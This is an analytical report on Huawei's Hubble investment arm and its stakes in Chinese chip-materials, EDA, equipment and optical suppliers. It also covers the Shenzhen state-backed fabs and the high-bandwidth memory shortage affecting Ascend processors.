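HHCK, in Jiangsu, makes the epoxy compound that encloses finished chips to protect them from heat, moisture and knocks. KrASIA ranked it second among Chinese makers of heat-resistant compounds, so factories evidently use its products in volume. In late 2025 HHCK announced it was buying the largest Chinese maker for 1.6 billion yuan ($224 million), paying with new shares, convertible bonds and cash, according to its August 2025 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

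The purchase should give HHCK more customers and cheaper raw materials, but it doesn't in itself replace any imports, because it mostly joins two existing Chinese businesses. It is still unclear whether HHCK can supply compound for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers also enclose HBM stacks in a moulding compound, but a stack of thin chips is much harder to fill and cool than an ordinary package. HHCK's rank in the overall Chinese market is no evidence that its compound is good enough for HBM, and there is no sign yet that any memory maker uses it in volume.

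Suzhou Carbon Semiconductor is a much longer-term investment. It works on wafers covered with carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that could one day replace silicon in the working part of a transistor. No factory mass-produces processors this way, so Huawei can't expect the company to ease its supply gaps soon.

### Chip-design software

Hubble's best-known EDA investment is the 15% stake it took in NineCube in December 2020. Chan noted in *Huawei investment arm takes stake in Chinese EDA firm* that many observers saw the deal as an attempt to strengthen Huawei's chip design. But a stake in one EDA company falls far short of a full set of tools.

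Each step of chip design needs its own software. Engineers first describe in code what the chip should do, and a synthesis program turns the code into a network of simple circuits. Other programs place the circuits on the chip and connect them with wires. Engineers then simulate the result to check its speed and power use, and make sure the layout follows the factory's rules. A large processor contains billions of transistors, and an undetected error can waste months of work and an expensive production run.

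Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens (which owns Mentor Graphics) sell tools for nearly all of these steps, and their tools work closely with the data that factories provide about their manufacturing processes. A Chinese company that offers a good simulator fills one gap, but Huawei still needs tools for the other steps, and the tools have to work together.

There is no good public evidence that designers have used NineCube's software for an advanced chip, or that it sells in volume. Huawei may still have made progress in EDA, since it has other Chinese partners, including Empyrean, and can write software itself. But any such progress is hard to credit to Hubble's stake in NineCube.

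### Factory equipment

RSLaser, in Beijing, makes the 193-nanometre lasers that supply the light in lithography machines, according to SMM's *Huawei's latest investment in lithography machine* (2021). Hubble invested in June 2021, when China's contract chipmakers still relied mainly on foreign equipment, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei ramps up investment in chipmaking as US sanctions bite* (2021). The Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the largest shareholder, with 26.6%. Hubble was the seventh largest, with 4.76%, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei quietly powers up chipmaking investments* (2021).

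IEEE ComSoc reports that Hubble paid 82 million yuan for its 4.76% stake in RSLaser, but that figure is uncertain because the business site Verdict reports 9.6 million. The first figure would value RSLaser at about 1.7 billion yuan and the second at about 200 million. The 82 million may have been the total from all the investors in that round, or the 9.6 million may have been only the part of Hubble's payment that went into registered capital.

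Besides a laser, a lithography machine needs extremely precise lenses and a moving platform that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres. ASML owns the American laser maker Cymer and does not need a Chinese supplier. RSLaser's success therefore depends largely on whether a Chinese company can build a competitive machine around its laser. Even then, a 193-nanometre laser could not produce extreme-ultraviolet light, which requires a completely different source.

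Skyverse, in Shenzhen, makes machines that inspect wafers for defects, a field led by the American company KLA. KrASIA names both Skyverse and Allsemi, in Ningbo, as makers of production equipment, but having equipment to sell is only a first step toward replacing foreign suppliers. A factory may use a Chinese inspection machine for the easier layers of a chip and keep its KLA machines for the rest, so even strong sales would not prove that Skyverse had replaced KLA in advanced chips.

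Aerotech makes the valves and pipes that carry gases to chipmaking machines, and it was expanding a factory in Hebei in late 2025. These parts may be easier to replace than a lithography laser, but a leak or contamination can still stop a production line. Hubble has also invested in Xianpu, which makes gas purification equipment, according to Pandaily.

Chinese equipment makers should have plenty of potential customers. The industry association SEMI expects China to spend $94 billion between 2026 and 2028 on equipment for factories that use 300-millimetre wafers, more than any other region, according to KrASIA. But much of that money could go to foreign suppliers. Companies like Aerotech can also grow with the wider Chinese industry without selling much to Huawei.

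In 2021 Huawei hoped to use its investees' products on its own production lines within three to five years, according to IEEE ComSoc. Some of the materials were ready when the five years ended in mid-2026, but there is still no public evidence of a factory making advanced chips in volume with RSLaser's lasers.

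## How has Hubble's role changed since 2022?

In its first three years, Hubble mostly bought shares in companies whose products Huawei needed. Since then it has bought more slowly, sold some of its older holdings and backed a few companies that look more like customers for Huawei than suppliers. Other companies, several of them owned by the Shenzhen city government, have largely taken on the biggest gaps in the supply chain, such as chip factories and lithography.

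### Registration as a fund manager

Hubble registered with the Asset Management Association of China as a private fund manager in January 2022. A Chinese company needs this registration to raise money privately from outside investors and manage it for them. Hubble had been investing its own money, which doesn't require registration.

There is no public sign that Hubble has raised outside money since 2022. Huawei has plenty of cash, and its goals could conflict with those of outside investors, who would want the best return. Huawei might want Hubble to keep supporting a struggling supplier that makes a part Huawei can't buy elsewhere.

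The registration may have been mainly a formality for the Shenzhen partnership, which Huawei had set up nine months earlier. Many Chinese investment funds are partnerships. If it was a formality, Hubble gained the option of raising outside money but may not have planned to use it.

### From buying to selling

Hubble's portfolio had 37 companies in June 2021. *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (Tsai and Li) cites a South Korean report that Hubble had invested in at least 79 by mid-2023. By June 2025 the total was over 100. Hubble added about 20 companies a year up to mid-2023 and perhaps 10 a year afterwards. The slowdown is only likely, because the counts come from different sources and the later two are minimums.

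Meanwhile, more of the older investees went public. Pandaily counted seven listed investees in 2022, and Gao and Li put the number at over a dozen in June 2025. MaxOne listed in Shanghai in December 2025. The silicon carbide maker SICC, listed in Shanghai since January 2022, added a Hong Kong listing in August 2025, and Epiworld and Tianyu have since listed in Hong Kong too.

Once a company has listed and any lock-up has ended, Hubble can sell its shares on the market, and the gains can be large. In July 2020, Hubble paid 22.61 yuan a share for 7% of Oriental Semiconductor, which makes power chips. By the time of Pandaily's article, the shares cost 228 yuan, about ten times as much.

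Hubble seems to have made some of its early investments because it expected the companies to go public. In September 2020 it paid 50 million yuan for 2 million shares in Focuslight, a laser company that had already started the listing process. It had invested in Dosilicon, which makes small memory chips, four months before that company filed its prospectus. Profit evidently mattered to some extent from the start, so later sales of Hubble's stakes don't necessarily mean that Huawei changed Hubble's purpose.

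Hubble's best-documented sale is of SICC shares. It first invested 110 million yuan in SICC in August 2019 and held 6.34% before the company's Hong Kong listing. By mid-December 2025 its stake had fallen to 5.00%, only partly because it sold shares.

| Point in time | Hubble's shares | Hubble's stake | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Hong Kong listing | 27.26 million | 6.34% | |
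| 20 August 2025 | 27.26 million | 5.71% | SICC issued new shares in Hong Kong |
| After the listing was complete | 27.26 million | 5.63% (calculated) | SICC issued further shares under the underwriters' option |
| 16 December 2025 | 24.23 million | 5.00% | Hubble sold 3.03 million shares from 28 October |

The August figure comes from the financial data service etnet, and the sales figures from Zhitong Finance's *Tianyue Advanced (02631) was reduced by a total of 3.031,600 shares* (2025). The stake fell by 1.34 percentage points, of which 0.71 came from the new shares and 0.63 from Hubble's sales. Hubble sold about a ninth of its holding, though the percentages alone might suggest that it sold a fifth.

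Hubble wasn't the only large shareholder in SICC (天岳先进) to reduce its stake. An investment fund in Jinan went from 8.10% to 7.88%, again because SICC issued new shares and the fund sold some of its own (天岳先进's *关于持股5%以上股东持股比例变动触及1%刻度的提示性公告* (2025)).

Hubble stopped selling when its stake was almost exactly 5%. Chinese rules require shareholders with 5% or more to announce open-market sales in advance, so any further selling by Hubble will be harder to follow.

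Hubble has sold most, and perhaps all, of its shares in the analog chip designer 3PEAK. It held 4.8 million shares, or 6%, when the company listed in 2020. On 31 March 2026 Hubble was not among 3PEAK's ten largest shareholders, the smallest of which held 1.36 million shares, or 0.99%. New share issues can't explain the drop, because 4.8 million shares would still have been about 3.5% of the company.

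This makes 3PEAK a useful test of whether a sale ends the supply relationship. Huawei's purchases rose from 1.7 million yuan in 2018 to 170 million in 2019, around the time Hubble invested, according to Pandaily. If those orders had depended on Hubble's stake, they should have fallen when Hubble sold. But in the first quarter of 2026, 3PEAK's sales of chips for base stations, servers and optical modules were growing, and its total shipments were up more than 50% from a year earlier. 3PEAK doesn't name the buyers, but Huawei is a very large maker of base stations, so it would be surprising if it had stopped buying altogether.

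By contrast, CaiQin, which makes base-station filters, lost most of its revenue in the years after Hubble bought its stake. Neither case suggests that Hubble's stakes have much effect on how long Huawei keeps ordering from a supplier.

### Robots and industrial software

In May 2025 Hubble took a 1.43% stake in Spirit AI, a Hangzhou company that makes humanoid robots and the AI models that control them. Spirit AI was then little more than a year old. TrendForce's *Huawei Hubble Invested in AI and Software Start-Ups* (2025) called the deal Huawei's first move into robotics, but the same article describes Huawei's existing work with the robot maker Leju and cooperation agreements with more than a dozen companies. The deal was more likely Hubble's first investment in robotics.

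Spirit AI, a robot company, may appeal to Hubble mainly as a user of Huawei's products, since it doesn't fill a gap in Huawei's chip supply. Industry insiders cited by TrendForce thought its models could run on Huawei's Ascend processors and work with its Pangu AI models and HarmonyOS operating system. If Spirit AI succeeds, it could then become a customer for Huawei's AI chips. This would reverse the usual relationship, because Hubble's earlier investees mostly sold to Huawei.

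Hubble's other investment that month was closer to its earlier investments. Tongyuan, in Suzhou, makes software for simulating complex machines. Engineers can model a machine's mechanical parts, circuits, fluids and heat together and see how a change in one affects the others. The software can also help design chips and antennas. Tongyuan says it wants to build AI tools that run on MindSpore, Huawei's software for training AI models, but a Chinese supplier of engineering software would be useful to Huawei even without those tools.

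Gao and Li describe a broader move into AI applications, including smart devices, sensors and robot motor controls. According to Chinese media reports they cite, Hubble began with domestic substitution, or replacing foreign suppliers with Chinese ones, and now looks for new technology that fits Ascend and HarmonyOS.

By 2022, Hubble had already invested in sodium batteries and in lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect objects, so the change since then is less sharp than it appears. The Chinese outlet IC Views, cited by Pandaily, linked those deals to Huawei's car business. Hubble's 1.43% stake in one robot company is also small, even by its own standards.

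### Optical links for AI data centres

Optics has become more important to Huawei because AI systems need fast links between processors. Training a large model can take thousands of processors, which each do part of the calculation and have to keep exchanging results. A slow link leaves expensive processors idle. Huawei especially needs fast links because its processors are generally weaker than Nvidia's best, and it compensates by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, for example, joins 384 Ascend chips.

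Copper cables carry the fastest signals only a few metres, so longer connections use light in glass fibres. A laser and a modulator turn the electrical signal into light at one end, and a detector turns it back at the other.

Silicon emits very little light, so it is a poor material for the laser. Indium phosphide turns electric current into light efficiently, at infrared wavelengths that travel well through glass fibre. As with silicon carbide, one company may make the wafers and another may grow thin layers on them. The indium phosphide layers become lasers and detectors.

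Hubble has invested in several of these steps. *Huawei Hubble builds China's InP optical chip stack* (Li, 2026) describes investments since 2019 in companies that make lasers, optical components and transmission chips. In November 2026, DIGITIMES counted minority stakes in 22 optical companies. That would be about a fifth of all the companies Hubble has backed, though the two totals come from different dates.

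Xinyao, a subsidiary of the germanium producer Yunnan Germanium, is the clearest example in indium phosphide wafers. Hubble bought a 23.91% stake in December 2020, which was unusually large for Hubble, though later investors may have diluted it.

Vertilite, an optical chip company in which Huawei holds 4%, opened a 550 million yuan plant in Jiangsu in September 2025, according to KrASIA. The plant cost more than 18 times the 30 million yuan Hubble paid for its stake in Xinyao, which suggests that other investors or lenders have to finance much of the expansion.

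This mostly looks like an old strategy that has become more valuable. Hubble was already buying into optical chips in late 2019, and it invested in Xinyao and the laser maker Everbright Photonics in late 2020, about two years before ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Huawei had good reason to want optical parts then, because telephone and internet networks also run on fibre. The companies' products now suit data centres, where operators are installing links of 800 gigabits a second and preparing for links two and four times as fast.

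Huawei's own use of optics has changed more clearly. In September 2026 the company showed a module that carries 7.2 terabits a second, nine times as much as an 800-gigabit link, according to TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026). The module sits close to the processor instead of at the edge of the circuit board, so the electrical signal travels a shorter distance through copper, which saves power.

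Two months earlier, Huawei had joined more than 20 Chinese companies and research bodies, including China Mobile and Baidu, in setting a common standard for such modules (Li, 2026, *Huawei joins China Mobile, Baidu to build China's first NPO optical interconnect*). If several suppliers make parts to the same standard, a buyer can switch between them. Hubble's optical investees could benefit by selling to companies other than Huawei, but they would also face more direct competition.

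American companies sometimes meet the same need by buying a supplier outright. The chip designer Marvell, for instance, has announced that it will acquire Lumentum, a large laser maker. Hubble's approach costs Huawei less and spreads the risk over many companies, but doesn't give Huawei control of any of them.

### Who is working on the largest gaps?

A chip factory costs far more than Hubble has ever had available to spend. Tsai and Li report that one phase of a Dongguan research complex they link to Huawei would cost an estimated $4.3 billion. That is more than ten times the roughly $400 million Huawei had put into the original Hubble company by January 2021.

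The money for such projects seems to come largely from local governments. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city-owned investor, funds several companies that reportedly work closely with Huawei:

- SiCarrier makes chipmaking equipment.
- PXW and PST run chip factories.
- SwaySure makes memory chips.

Huawei's connection with these companies differs from a Hubble investment. Hubble's holdings, such as its 4.80% stake in MaxOne, are listed in public company registers and stock exchange filings. Tsai and Li describe the Shenzhen chip factories as wholly owned by the city's investment group. The evidence for Huawei's role in them is mostly press reports citing unnamed sources. One industry insider told South Korean media that "all of these companies are recognized as being under Huawei". None of the companies publicly acknowledges such a link.

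The evidence for close cooperation is strongest for SiCarrier. Huawei has transferred about a dozen patents to it, and the two have exchanged staff, but this doesn't show that Huawei controls the company. The United States put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024.

SiCarrier also has ties to Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company developing a lithography machine. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began trials of the machine in September 2025 and plans to use it on production lines in 2027. If the machine works, it would ease a much bigger shortage than any one of Hubble's investees could.

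The South Korean reports make a stronger claim, that Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven companies with 11 chip factories, at least five of which could make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation. These claims need some caution because a factory that can make a few such chips may not be able to make them cheaply or in large numbers, and "control" could mean anything from running the factory to being its main customer.

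### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Ascend processors need, is the clearest gap that neither Hubble nor the Shenzhen companies have closed. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026. Huawei does sell processors with HBM under its own name but hasn't said who makes the memory.

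Huawei has told some customers that most of the memory for the Ascend 960DT, its next top AI processor, will come from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. It has also asked some customers to find the memory themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) attributes this to a report by The Information, which spoke to Huawei customers and others who know Huawei's supply chain. US export rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China. Both say they comply, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

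The Information relied heavily on anonymous sources, but prices also point to a severe shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, according to Reuters reporting in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its Chinese rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Since several companies raised prices at once, the shortage isn't just a result of poor planning at Huawei.

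Hubble has little to offer in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dosilicon's small memory chips can't replace HBM, and SwaySure, which makes DRAM, the basic type of memory used in HBM, isn't a Hubble investment. The most likely Chinese supplier is probably CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. Wang (2026) reported in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that the wider memory shortage has raised CXMT's profits and given it more money to expand into HBM.

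Huawei and CXMT will both present memory research at a major chip-design conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. Such research can precede volume production by years, so it is weak evidence of how soon the shortage will end.

### Is Huawei organising a national supply chain?

Hmaidi sees Huawei as the organiser of a national chip supply chain, while Tang Jin of Mizuho Bank, quoted by Gao and Li, says Huawei wants one "it can fully control". Much supports Hmaidi's view. Huawei knows what the chain lacks, can test new products and is large enough to give a supplier its first big order. It also appears to work with state-funded companies on the most expensive projects.

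Judging by Hubble's investments, Huawei seems unlikely to have full control over China's chip supply chain. Hubble's stakes are mostly under 10%, it has been selling some of them, and companies such as SICC do much of their business abroad. Huawei may have more say over the Shenzhen companies, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

The United States will find it difficult to restrict a network like this by listing companies one at a time. Hubble alone has backed over 100, and new ones can appear faster than officials can investigate them. SiCarrier had existed for more than three years before the United States added it to the Entity List. But the HBM shortage shows that restrictions on a product can still hurt Huawei when only a few companies in the world make it, no matter how many domestic suppliers Huawei has.

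Nikkei's late-2025 article, which KrASIA republished, suggests that China remains far behind partly because it is trying to build a supply chain around Huawei that covers every field. American chip companies such as Nvidia instead rely on specialist partners in Asia and Europe. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huawei would presumably still be using TSMC's factories if the United States allowed it. Even so, China has to pay to develop products that foreign companies already make well, and its engineers can't work on everything at once.
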